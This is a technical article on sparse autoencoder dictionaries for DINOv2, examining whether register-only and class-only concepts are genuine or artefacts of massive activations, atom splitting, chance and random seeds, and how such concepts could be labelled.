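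Fel and colleagues examined the strength and frequency of each concept over all tokens together. Concepts that fire less often tend to be stronger, although concepts with similar frequencies can differ a lot in strength. Splitting this comparison by token type would need only one more running total, which counts firings instead of adding up codes.

Frequencies are comparable only if they refer to the same set of tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) trained separate SAEs on the registers, the outlier tokens and the full set of tokens of DINOv2-S, a smaller model than the one Fel and colleagues studied. Most atoms in every SAE fired rarely, but some atoms in the register and outlier SAEs fired more often than those in the full-set SAEs. Part of this difference could come from the denominator. A concept that fires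 on half of all registers and no other tokens has a frequency of 50% in a register-only dataset, but 0.8% in a dataset with all 261 tokens per image.

### How strict is "exclusive"?

Under the strictest definition, a register-only concept has a code of exactly zero on every class and patch token in the dataset. This test is possible because the SAE's selection step makes exact zeros common. Fel and colleagues write that concepts fire "exclusively" on a token type, which suggests the strict test, but they don't state a numerical criterion.

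The result of the strict test depends on the number of images. Suppose a register concept also fires on one in every 100 million patch tokens. With 10,000 images, it has a 97% chance of never firing on a patch token and so passing as register-only. With 1.4 million images, the chance is 3%. Strict counts from datasets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

A threshold is more stable, such as calling a concept register-only if at least 99% of its firings are on registers. But thresholds treat the class token and the registers differently. Suppose two concepts each fire in 1% of 1.4 million images, one on the class token and the other on all four registers, and both also fire by accident on one in a million patches. The register concept fires four times as often on its own tokens, so the accidental firings are a smaller share of its total.

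| | Firings on its own token type | Firings on patches | Share on its own type | Strict test | 99% threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class concept | 14,000 | 358 | 97.5% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Register concept | 56,000 | 358 | 99.4% | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The accidental firings are equally common, but they count more against the class concept because each image has only one class token. Comparing firing rates per token would avoid this. The strict test is almost equally strict for both kinds of concept, because in each image a class-only concept must not fire on any of 260 other tokens and a register-only concept must not fire on any of 257. If Fel and colleagues used this test, its strictness alone probably doesn't explain why they found hundreds of register-only concepts and only one class-only concept.

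The number of firings needed to show that a concept fires on only one token type also depends on the type. If a concept with no preference fired five times independently, the chance that all five were on registers would be less than one in a billion, but the chance that all five were on patches would be 91%. Even a few firings can therefore be good evidence that a concept prefers registers, while a rare concept can easily look patch-only by chance. Showing with 95% confidence that a concept avoids the class token takes about 780 firings. In practice the number would be higher, because neighbouring patches often fire together and don't count as independent evidence.

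BatchTopK sets low scores to zero, so a concept can also pass the strict test when its scores on other tokens fall just below the cutoff. Recording the scores before the selection step would reveal these cases.

Concepts can be sorted into seven groups by the token types they fire on: three exclusive groups that each cover one type, three groups that each cover two types, and one group that covers all three. In their text, Fel and colleagues describe only the exclusive groups. These leave out any concept that fires on the class token and the registers but never on patches, even though such a concept is just as detached from any place in the image as a register-only concept. If there were hundreds of these, the class token would look much less unusual. The counts needed for the exclusive groups are enough to calculate the size of all seven.

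### Results for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues found that entropy varies continuously across concepts, with no sharp gap between concentrated and spread-out ones. Most concepts are spread out, but three kinds have distinctly low entropy.

| Group | Number | Where they fire |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out concepts | Most of the 32,000 | Many positions, with little preference |
| Position concepts | A "significant subset", together with the other low-entropy concepts | One part of the grid, such as the left or the bottom |
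| Class-only concept | 1 | The class token of every image |
| Register-only concepts | "Hundreds" | Registers only |

They also report that many concepts fire only on patch tokens. This group is broader than the position concepts, since a patch-only concept can fire anywhere in the grid.

The paper's text gives no exact number of register-only concepts, only "hundreds". If that means between 200 and 999, these concepts make up between 0.6% and 3.1% of the dictionary, a range that includes the registers' 1.5% share of the tokens.

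### Position concepts

Some concepts with low entropy fire mainly on the left of the image or mainly at the bottom. Fel and colleagues suggest this may be due to leftover positional encoding, regularities in the training images, or simple geometric features that tend to appear in certain places.

Turning the images upside down would help to show whether a "bottom" concept responds to grass and floors or encodes position. The concept should move to the top of the inverted image if it responds to them, and stay at the bottom if it encodes position. A "left" concept is less likely to reflect regularities in photographs, because the left and right halves of photographs differ less in content than the top and bottom.

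Three position concepts also fire unusually often. They are weakly active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. A concept that fired on the left half of every image would fire about 179 million times in 1.4 million images, roughly 2,000 times as often as the average concept. A concept can therefore be tied to a fairly specific part of the image and still be one of the most frequently active in the dictionary.

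The coarseness of these concepts is consistent with an experiment that did not use the SAE. Fel and colleagues took tokens from 1 million images and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict a token's position from its vector. The classifiers could recover a patch's exact position up to layer 8, after which accuracy fell sharply. By the final layers, information about patch position had shrunk to about two dimensions, roughly one for horizontal and one for vertical position. Averaging the vectors at each position, instead of training a classifier, gave consistent results.

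Two dimensions are enough to encode "left" or "bottom" but provide little information for picking out one particular patch. At the model's output, near-zero entropy is therefore more likely to indicate a class or register concept than a patch concept. Earlier layers still contain exact positions, so single-patch concepts are more plausible there, and low entropy would be poor evidence of a class or register concept.

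The two dimensions may also explain why left and right have separate concepts. Codes can't be negative, so an atom whose code grows towards the left can't also represent the right by going below zero. Left, right and bottom would cover the grid if the SAE's constant vector already represented the top. Comparing the constant with the average vector of the top row would test this guess.

### The class-only concept

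Fel and colleagues link the single class-only concept to the class token's positional embedding and suggest that it may work like an "ID" or "passport". This embedding is the same for every image, so the class token's position and identity are equivalent here.

The experiment with the linear classifier supports this reading, since the classifier could still identify the class token in the last layers.

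The concept is active in every image, but its strength could vary, and a footprint doesn't show this because it averages over images. If the strength were always between 9.9 and 10.1, the concept would do little more than label the token. If it ranged from 2 to 18 and was higher for, say, crowded scenes, the concept would also carry information about the image. The standard deviation of the concept's code across images would be a simple first check for this variation.

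The label could also come from the class token's learned starting vector, or from updates that are similar for every image, rather than from the positional embedding. A high cosine similarity between the atom and the positional embedding would favour the explanation that Fel and colleagues propose. A higher similarity to the average class token at the output would suggest a more general label.

### The register-only concepts

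Token identity can explain only about four of the register-only concepts, one for each register. Fel and colleagues similarly argue that the concepts are too many and too varied to be explained by position. They interpret the concepts as global properties of the image, such as lighting and motion blur.

The paper does not report whether a typical register-only concept fires on one register or on all four, so the count of these concepts may overstate the number of distinct properties. Suppose the model stores a property such as blur in all four registers, but each register's vector has a different constant part. The SAE might then learn a separate "blur" atom for each register, and 400 register-only atoms could represent only 100 properties. There is only one class token, so it can't produce such copies. Copying could therefore inflate the imbalance by up to a factor of four, which is far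 too little to explain a ratio of hundreds to one.

Footprint entropy would give a quick indication. For a strictly register-only concept, it has to lie between 0 and 1.39 nats:

| Registers with equal average activation | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.39 |

Values near 0 for most register-only concepts would mean that each register has its own set of concepts, while values near 1.39 would mean that the registers share one set. But a concept can reach 1.39 either by firing on all four registers at once or by firing on a single register that differs from image to image. Telling these cases apart requires counting how many registers the concept fires on in each image.

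*DinoVision* makes individual concepts easy to inspect by showing each one's activation on the 16 × 16 grid, with the class token and registers below it. However, the data format that the Kempner Institute describes has only one activation energy and one firing count per concept, without separating them by token type, so those fields aren't enough to recalculate the footprints or count the exclusive concepts.

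Fel and colleagues' counts also come from one model and one layer. Varma and colleagues have released SAEs for the small, base and large versions of DINOv2 at layers 4, 8 and 11, including dictionaries for the full set of tokens. Footprints from these would show whether register-only concepts become more common with depth or model size. The released dictionaries have only 2,048 atoms, of which about 31 would be register-only if atoms were divided in proportion to tokens. That is far fewer than in a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, even if the model used its registers in the same way.

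### Few exclusive concepts, but possibly a lot of content

A blog post by Fel and colleagues says that only a single concept "systematically fires on cls", but the paper makes the narrower claim that only one concept fires on the class token and nowhere else. Any number of other concepts may fire on both the class token and other tokens. Taken literally, the blog post's wording would wrongly imply that almost no other concepts fire on the class token.

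An invented dictionary of six concepts shows how different the two claims are. The numbers are average activations.

| Concept | Class token | Register | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Exclusive concepts | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Concepts in use | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Register tokens have the most exclusive concepts but use the fewest concepts overall. Patch tokens use more concepts but share all of them with other token types.

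The same can hold in DINOv2. If the class token has eight active codes, the average for all tokens, one is the class-only concept and the other seven are concepts that also fire on other tokens. With only 1,000 shared concepts to choose from, there are about 2 × 10^17 possible sets of seven, before counting differences in strength. The class token also has useful content in practice, since *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* reports that a classifier reading it reached 73.2% accuracy on a version of DINOv2 without registers.

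The class token may share concepts with patches because attention builds its content by averaging transformed patch vectors, and because both token types help recognise objects. According to Fel and colleagues, DINOv2's final classifier uses the class token together with the average of the patches. A concept such as "rabbit" could therefore be useful on both, and a single atom could represent it if the concept's direction were similar enough in the two token types.

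To measure how much a token type contains, a researcher can use the same table of averages but normalise it differently. A footprint takes one concept and compares its activation across tokens. Taking one token and comparing the activation of all concepts on it gives

q_t(j) = ω_j(t) / Σ_i ω_i(t)

The entropy of these proportions shows how many concepts the token uses across the dataset. The sum of q_t(j) over the exclusive concepts is the share of the token's activation that they account for. Hundreds of register-only concepts might account for 90% of the activation on registers, or for only 5% if they are rare and weak. In the second case, most of the activation on registers would come from concepts that also fire on other tokens.

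## Checking that the pattern is not made by the dictionary

Hundreds of register-only atoms may not correspond to hundreds of distinct properties found only in register tokens. An SAE can use dozens of atoms to represent one strong signal or one continuous property. It can also learn separate atoms for the same content on different token types, and a rare atom can activate on only one token type by chance. Chance is easy to rule out as the main explanation for DINOv2's register-only concepts, but the other explanations remain possible.

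### Very long vectors

Massive activations can make one direction account for nearly all the variance in a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this mainly in language models. They found that 70–99.9% of the variance in middle layers lay along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. An SAE must reconstruct that direction almost perfectly to get a low error, but it can do so in infinitely many ways.

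Suppose a token's vector is 10 units long and points in the dominant direction v, and let u be any direction perpendicular to v. A single atom equal to v reconstructs the token with a code of 10. These two atoms do just as well with codes of 10 each, because their u parts cancel:

d_1 = 0.5 v + 0.87 u

d_2 = 0.5 v − 0.87 u

TopK and BatchTopK limit only the number of active codes, so they don't favor the single atom when the limit leaves room for more. The atoms the SAE learns then depend on its random starting weights. Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for atoms that share the dominant direction in this way.

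Tiles also look more important than they are. In the example, removing only d_1 gives a squared error of 100, the same as removing both atoms, because d_1 no longer cancels the u part of d_2. If the atoms leaned further away from v, removing one would give a larger error than removing both.

Delisle and Tan ranked atoms by how much a model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. They counted an atom as shared if another training run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important atoms did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms picked at random. Tiles made up about 1% of the active atoms but were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

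Their remedy, called bypass, removes the dominant direction before training. With a measured from the mean activation, the SAE receives

a′ = a − (v · a) v

and the removed part goes back into the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the proportion of the top 50 atoms that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving the SAE unchanged and excluding every atom whose squared cosine with v was 0.01 or more worked nearly as well, with 77.5–96% recurring.

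A penalty on the size of the codes also helps. In the example, the codes add up to 10 with one atom and 20 with two, so the penalty favours the single atom. Adding the penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. BatchTopK, which Fel and colleagues used for DINOv2, lacks this penalty and showed the same problem as TopK in the affected language models.

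Llama-3.1-8B, one of the language models, shows how this could produce token-exclusive atoms. Its massive activations sit mainly on the token that marks the beginning of a text. Delisle and Tan found 62 tiles that fired almost exclusively on that token, and only 3% of them recurred in another run. Someone counting exclusive atoms would have found dozens for that token, although they mostly rebuilt one strong signal.

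A register could play the same role in DINOv2. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations appeared on the same register in each of four test images. If the base model has such a register, its tiles should fire on that register in almost every image and point partly in the dominant direction. A concept that responds only to blurred photographs would not behave this way. A useful first check would be to plot how many images each register-only atom fires on.

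### The test on DINOv2

Delisle and Tan also trained BatchTopK SAEs on DINOv2-B, with and without registers. They used layer 8 patch tokens from 512 training images and 128 test images, and three random seeds. Each SAE had 6,144 atoms, with an average of 32 active codes.

| | No registers | No registers, with bypass | Four registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along the dominant direction | 96.2% | 96.2% | 4.0% |
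| Longest patch vector compared with the median | 57 times | 57 times | 1.7 times |
| Variance unexplained, total | 1.3% | 1.3% | 42.8% |
| Variance unexplained, outside the dominant direction | 34.3% | 33.3% | 44.1% |
| Atoms that recur in another run | 28.8% | 16.6% | 15.9% |

Without registers, the SAE misses a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, even though it appears to explain almost all of the total variance. Bypass barely reduces the missed variance, and it lowers the proportion of atoms that recur. This proportion may fall because some atoms in the ordinary SAE matched only by sharing the dominant direction. The last row covers all active atoms instead of the 50 most important, so it doesn't contradict the language-model results, but it also gives no evidence that bypass makes vision dictionaries more reproducible.

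The very long patches are unexpected, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found no outlier tokens in the base model. The layer or the images may explain the difference. Delisle and Tan used CIFAR-100 images, which are only 32 × 32 pixels before enlargement.

In the model with registers, no direction dominates the patches, which is reassuring for patch concepts. But the test excluded class and register activations, where a dominant signal would most affect the count of register-only concepts. If one register were 57 times as long as each of the other 260 tokens, it would account for about 93% of the combined squared length of all 261 tokens.

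Fel and colleagues' reconstruction score is compatible with this possibility. Their SAE explains more than 88% of the variance with eight active codes per token, whereas Delisle and Tan's explains 57% for the patches of the model with registers, using 32. Fel and colleagues had far more images, a larger dictionary and a different layer, any of which could account for the gap. A dominant register direction could too. If a direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, then

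unexplained elsewhere = total unexplained / (1 − w)

With 12% unexplained in total and w = 0.75, the SAE would miss 48% of everything else.

Measuring w over all 261 tokens would show whether there is a problem. If there is, the next step would be to retrain with bypass and recount the exclusive atoms, or to exclude the atoms that lean towards the dominant direction. About 0.6% of random directions in 768 dimensions exceed the 0.01 cutoff, so losing two or three of 400 register-only atoms would mean little. Losing a hundred would mean that tiles had inflated the count.

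### One property, many atoms

An SAE can also split a property that has several dimensions into many atoms. Suppose the model represents the direction of the light in a photograph as a point on a circle. Two numbers are enough to describe any point on the circle, but an SAE could instead learn 12 atoms at 30° intervals and activate only one at a time. Every light direction would then lie within 15° of an atom, and the nearest atom would reconstruct at least 93% of the squared length. Using one code instead of two helps when a token has only eight active codes on average. If the model stored light direction only on registers, this one property would produce 12 register-only atoms.

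*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of splitting in Inception v1. Individual neurons and SAE atoms each responded to curves within a narrow range of orientations, while a single unit of the paper's own method, the block-sparse featurizer, covered all orientations.

A block-sparse featurizer replaces single atoms with blocks of b directions. For block g, the code z_g is a list of b numbers, which can be negative, and D_g contains the block's directions. The reconstruction is

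â = Σ_g z_g D_g

In two of the three versions, only the k blocks with the largest code lengths ‖z_g‖ stay active. This length measures how strongly a concept is present, and the individual numbers in z_g identify its variant. In the lighting example, one block could represent the whole circle.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested block-sparse featurizers on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. On average, the block-sparse featurizers recovered 93–97% of a shape's variance, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. This advantage was to be expected because the data followed the assumptions behind block-sparse featurizers.

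The results for DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, are better evidence. When each block could use 16 dimensions, it used only about three on average. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a separate account for Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that blocks rarely used more than four. They suggest this may be because photographs are projections of a three-dimensional world.

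Blocks also describe the activations in fewer bits. Specifying which eight of 32,000 atoms are active takes about 104 bits, while specifying which two of 8,000 four-dimensional blocks are active takes about 25. Either description then needs eight numbers to give the values. When Fel, Jacobs and colleagues included the bits needed for those numbers and for the remaining error, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description of DINOv3's activations.

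Fel and colleagues attribute several properties, including lighting, to register-only concepts in DINOv2. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested lighting in DINOv3 by rendering 12 three-dimensional models under a moving artificial sun. One block of their featurizer tracked the amount of light reaching the object and another tracked the shadows, regardless of the object. They trained the featurizer on patch tokens, so information about lighting is not confined to registers, at least in DINOv3.

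If each register-only property in DINOv2 took 12 atoms, 400 atoms would represent about 33 properties. The true number of atoms per property could be much lower or higher, depending on how finely the SAE divides each property. The class token has only one exclusive atom, so counting properties instead of atoms would lower only the registers' count and shrink the gap between the two. Training a block-sparse featurizer on all 261 tokens would let a researcher compare them directly by counting register-only blocks instead of atoms.

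An existing dictionary also allows a cheaper test. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, look for groups of atoms that fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. Atoms for different light directions, for example, should seldom be active on the same token. Let s_i be 1 if atom i fires and 0 if not. An Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, describes the probability of each combination as

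P(s) ∝ exp(Σ_i h_i s_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j)

Here h_i reflects how often atom i fires. J_ij is positive if atoms i and j fire together more often than the rest of the model predicts, and negative if they do so less often. On artificial data, groups of strongly linked atoms matched the true shapes. For 400 register-only atoms, we would need to estimate 79,800 links from 5.6 million register tokens, which is practical. Bhalla and colleagues warn that atoms responding to several properties make the grouping unreliable. They also found that comparing the atoms' directions is not always enough to find the groups.

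### Is there a correct number of concepts?

Counting blocks instead of atoms assumes that the activations determine how many parts there are. Fel and colleagues prove that, under their own hypothesis about DINOv2, they generally don't. In that hypothesis, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, a token is a sum of blends between landmark points. Each blend lies in a convex region, and the set of all possible sums of points from two such regions P and Q is their Minkowski sum:

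P ⊕ Q = {p + q : p in P, q in Q}

The Minkowski sum of a horizontal line of length 6 and a vertical line of length 2 is a 6 × 2 rectangle. Replacing the horizontal line with two horizontal lines, of lengths 4 and 2, gives the same rectangle, so a reader couldn't tell from the rectangle alone whether it was the sum of two lines or three.

The general proof uses the support function of a region, h(u), which measures how far the region extends in direction u. When regions add, so do their support functions:

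h_{P⊕Q}(u) = h_P(u) + h_Q(u)

Splitting a region into parts therefore means writing one function as a sum of others, and there are usually infinitely many ways to do that. Merging parallel line segments would make the split unique for the rectangle, but not for a regular hexagon, which can be written as a sum of either three line segments or two triangles.

The proof is based only on the shape of the region. Real data also show which points are common and which parts vary together, and this can favour one decomposition over another. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and the outputs of single heads as well. Mixtures of about ten landmark points per image reconstructed tokens at least as well as their SAE, which is some evidence for the hypothesis itself, but a method that chooses new landmarks for each image has an advantage over a fixed dictionary. The proof is a good reason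 not to treat an exact count as a fact about the model, but it doesn't show that the count for registers is too high.

### The same content under different atoms

An SAE might use different atoms for registers and patches even when both hold the same property. SAEs trained on models such as CLIP do this with images and text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes "split dictionaries", in which many atoms fire only on images or only on text even though the model gives matching images and captions similar vectors. The paper proves that, under certain technical assumptions, if a split dictionary exists for such vectors, so does an unsplit one that matches images with text better.

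The choice of encoder can affect whether an SAE finds concepts specific to one type of input or shared across types. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compared SAEs on four image-and-text models. Standard SAEs tended to learn atoms for either images or text, while an SAE based on matching pursuit found concepts that responded to both. Matching pursuit selects atoms one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

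The sparsity penalty can matter just as much. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations at once, on two layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B. The share of atoms that belonged almost entirely to one layer was 28% with the weakest of three penalties, about 1% with the strongest, and zero with TopK.

In DINOv2, the dictionary could learn a property such as blur as two separate concepts because registers and patches have different constant parts, just as it could for single registers. A researcher could check for this by comparing, across images, the strength of each register-only concept with the average strength of each patch concept. If a patch concept rose and fell with the register-only one, that would suggest the property isn't exclusive to registers. Retraining the dictionary after subtracting each token type's mean would show whether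 the two concepts merge.

The class token also has its own constant part but only one exclusive atom, so a difference in token type does not automatically split a dictionary. Splitting could still explain part of the imbalance if registers differ from patches more than the class token does.

### Chance

If an atom's firings fell on tokens at random, the probability that all n of them fell on registers would be (4/261)^n. The table shows how many of 32,000 atoms would appear exclusive to registers by chance if every atom fired n times. Because registers have higher average activation than patches, one column assumes that registers receive 10% of all firings instead of 1.5%.

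| Firings per atom | Class-only | Register-only | Register-only, if registers get 10% of firings | Patch-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 490 | 3,200 | 31,387 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 320 | 30,786 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 32 | 30,196 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26,372 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,625 |

Chance could produce hundreds of register-only atoms only if much of the dictionary had fired just once or twice. That is unrealistic, because atoms fired about 91,000 times on average. Rare patch-only concepts could be due to chance even at 100 firings, as the last column shows.

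The calculation treats firings as independent, but when an atom fires on all four registers of one unusual photograph, those four firings are only one piece of evidence. Counting images instead of tokens, and requiring at least ten images, would deal with this.

A shuffled baseline is more realistic than the formula. Each shuffle picks two tokens from the same image and two atoms, where atom A fires on the first token but not the second, and atom B fires on the second but not the first. It then swaps them, so that A fires on the second token and B on the first. After many swaps, the atoms are spread at random, but every token still has the same number of active atoms and every atom the same number of firings. If the real dictionary had 400 register-only atoms and the shuffled versions had three on average, chance would explain less than 1% of them. This test would not rule out tiles and split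 atoms, because they fire mostly on registers for reasons other than chance.

### Training again with different seeds

Repeating the training shows which atoms depend on the random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each atom in one SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of them. Many atoms recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

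The unstable atoms fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable atoms, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms to make up for the difference in frequency. A fair test of register-only atoms should therefore compare them with other atoms that fire about equally often.

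An atom that fails to recur may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms from different runs covered much the same subspace, even though the individual atoms differed. This can happen in as few as three dimensions, the typical size of a concept in DINOv3. Two sets of three perpendicular atoms can span the same space although no atom in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any atom in the other, so all six would fail the 0.7 test. Bhalla and colleagues likewise argue that instability is natural when several sets of atoms describe the same shape equally well.

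For token-exclusive concepts, the most important comparison between runs is the number of exclusive atoms. If five runs gave between 350 and 420 register-only atoms, the pattern would be robust even if many individual atoms changed. The next most important is whether a register-only atom's match in another run is also register-only. It would be sensible to remove the part that all register vectors share before matching, because two otherwise unrelated atoms that each had a cosine of 0.85 with that part would have a cosine of 0.72 with each other and count as a match.

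Comparing subspaces also requires a baseline. Delisle and Tan use the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 1 if the subspaces are identical. For two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, this average is already about 0.52, so a value of 0.6 for the register-only atoms would be weak evidence of agreement.

### What the published counts have passed

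Fel and colleagues use baselines for other questions. They shuffle how strongly pairs of concepts co-occur, and they compare the directions of their atoms with random directions. Neither baseline moves activations between token types. For stability, they rely on the archetypal constraint and earlier results with it, and they do not report how the number of exclusive concepts varies between runs.

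| Check | Result for DINOv2-B's register-only concepts |
|---|---|
| Recount without the dominant direction | Not reported; Delisle and Tan tested only patch tokens |
| Count blocks or groups instead of atoms | Not reported; the DINOv3 blocks come from patch tokens |
| Look for patch concepts with the same content | Not reported |
| Compare with chance | No shuffled baseline, but the arithmetic makes chance very unlikely |
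| Recount with other seeds | Not reported |

Varma and colleagues avoided part of the problem with long vectors in their SAEs for the small DINOv2 model. They rescaled registers, outliers and ordinary patches separately, so registers could not outweigh patches, and they penalized the size of the codes. The same choices would work in a shared dictionary.

The easiest check is to measure the average norm of each of the four registers in DINOv2-B, at the layer from which Fel and colleagues took their tokens. This requires no SAE and would show whether any register has a norm large enough to distort the dictionary.

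## Working out what token-specific concepts represent

Researchers usually label a patch concept by highlighting the patches where it fires and looking at what they show. This doesn't work for a register-only concept, because registers don't correspond to locations in the image. The concept's code is zero on all 256 patches, so its heat map is blank, and each image yields only one number per register. Heat maps can mislead even for patch concepts, and the methods that correct them also work for registers.

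### "Elsewhere" concepts

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts for classification is an "Elsewhere" concept, the kind that fires around an object but not on it. A heat map would suggest the label "grass" or "background". Fel and colleagues looked for the evidence behind these concepts with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how strongly the concept fires each time. The score of patch i is the average activation over all masks m that leave that patch visible:

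score_i = E[f(x ⊙ m) | m_i = 1]

Here x ⊙ m is the image with the hidden parts set to zero, and f gives the concept's activation. Suppose each mask hides a random half of the patches, and a rabbit fills exactly one patch. If the activation is 6 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the rabbit's patch scores 6 and every other patch scores 3. In explanations built from 8,000 masked copies each, the animal was consistently the most important region, even though the concept fired everywhere except on the animal.

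The masking shows where the evidence lies, but the meaning of "Elsewhere" concepts is less clear. In an earlier version of the paper, Fel and colleagues describe them as a learned negation, roughly "the object is present, but not here". In the version published at ICLR, they more cautiously call the evidence for negation suggestive and add that the model may simply be spreading evidence for the class over the background. This could help when part of the object is hidden, because the classifier averages over all patches. The masking results fit both readings.

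Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trace a concept's activation backwards instead of hiding parts of the image. Their preferred method, AttnLRP, starts from the activation on one token and divides it among the inputs that contributed, layer by layer, until every image patch has a score. In CLIP, a concept they call "Despair" fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor, but the high scores were on spilled pills elsewhere. The concept fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

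To test the scores, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and pasted in the original patches one by one. The concept's activation recovered faster when they added the patches with the highest scores first than when they added the patches with the highest activations first. They also examined the first 100 concepts in each layer by hand. Mismatches between activation and evidence were most common in layer 22, at about 14%, and rare before layer 9, where they all involved concepts that were active only on the class token. DINOv2's single class-only concept may therefore not be typical of other models or depths.

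RISE and AttnLRP can both be applied to a register's code because they need only a single number to explain. If a concept represents a property of the whole image, such as dim lighting, the scores should be spread across the image rather than concentrated on an object. RISE is riskier than AttnLRP for such concepts because its masks change the brightness and add edges, and a concept for lighting or blur could respond to those changes.

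### Labelling without a location

The simplest way to label a register concept is to find the images with the highest codes on any register and look for what they have in common. But they may have several things in common. For example, a concept for caustics, the ripples of light that water casts, would probably have many underwater photographs among its top images, so "fish", "blue" and "caustics" might all seem to be good labels.

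Captions from a vision-language model have the same problem. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts in the image encoders of two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. For each model, it examined the 300 concepts on which two labelling methods differed most in how well their labels matched where the concept fired. When the captioning model was given top images overlaid with a heat map, it described a background concept as an animal in 125 of the 300 cases for each model. When it was given only the active patches, it did so in 23 cases for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. The rates for typical concepts are probably lower, because Ferrando and colleagues chose cases with large differences. But a register-only concept has no active patches to isolate, so its captions must rely on whole images, where the captioning model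 can easily describe an object instead of the concept.

The other labelling method, steering, avoided this mistake. Ferrando and colleagues gave the model a blank white image, added a concept's atom to every token inside the image encoder, and prompted the language model to describe the image. To evaluate the labels, they generated new images from each label and measured how often these activated the concept more than a random photograph did, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For Gemma 3, labels from steering alone reached 67.5%, captions of top images with heat maps reached 79.1%, and a combination of the two reached 83.8%.

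Adapting steering to DINOv2's registers would require a language model that can take DINOv2's tokens as input. Steering should add the atom only to registers, and do so before the last block's attention layer so that attention can still pass it to other tokens. Testing labels with generated images is easier to adapt because it needs only a label and the register's code.

Controlled changes to a photograph give stronger evidence than top images because the rest of the photograph stays the same. Fel and colleagues tested the 100 concepts most important for estimating depth this way. They blurred the images in two ways, filtered out coarse structure, softly enhanced edges and warped the geometry. The concepts formed three main groups, responding to perspective, to shadows, and to changes in the amount of fine detail.

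They do not report the same experiment for register-only concepts. The table lists changes that would test the labels they propose, each with a control that should have less effect.

| Proposed label | Change to the photograph | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Blur along one direction, in several strengths | Equally strong blur in all directions |
| Lighting | Light the same scene from another side | Make the whole image brighter or darker |
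| Caustics | Add ripples of light | Add a random pattern with the same contrast |
| Wide-angle lens | Bend straight lines outwards | Zoom out without bending them |
| Artistic style | Repaint the picture in another style | Change only its colours |

If a concept represents motion blur, its code should rise steadily as directional blur gets stronger, whether the photograph shows a dog or a car. If it rises just as much with non-directional blur, the control, "blur" would be a better label.

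### Two accounts of what the tokens contain

Fel and colleagues report that register-only concepts do not correspond to objects, parts of objects or categories. The concepts they show respond to lighting style, motion blur, caustics, artistic style, and lens effects such as wide-angle distortion and shallow depth of field. They reached this view by inspecting the concepts, and they do not report how many of the hundreds of register-only concepts fit it. Their selected examples are good evidence that DINOv2 has such concepts on its registers, but weaker evidence that most register-only concepts are like this.

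*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. It examines registers added to already trained OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models without retraining. Across 1,000 images, the values in a register's vector varied more smoothly from one coordinate to the next than those in the class token or the average patch. Hong and colleagues note that this is not the same as smoothness in the image. However, it correlated moderately with the share of coarse structure in the picture, which fits the idea that registers hold broad properties of a scene. The correlation doesn't identify any particular property, and registers that a model learns in training may behave differently.

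Varma and colleagues reach a different conclusion. Their register and outlier SAEs use layer 8 of DINOv2-S, with the outliers taken from the version without registers. For each atom, they had Gemma 3 describe the nine patches with the strongest activations. They then looked for groups using UMAP, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The register features formed clusters for high-level semantic categories, while the outlier features were less varied and mostly concerned background and texture. They propose that outlier tokens are a "texture sink", which keeps texture from interfering with the rest of the model's processing.

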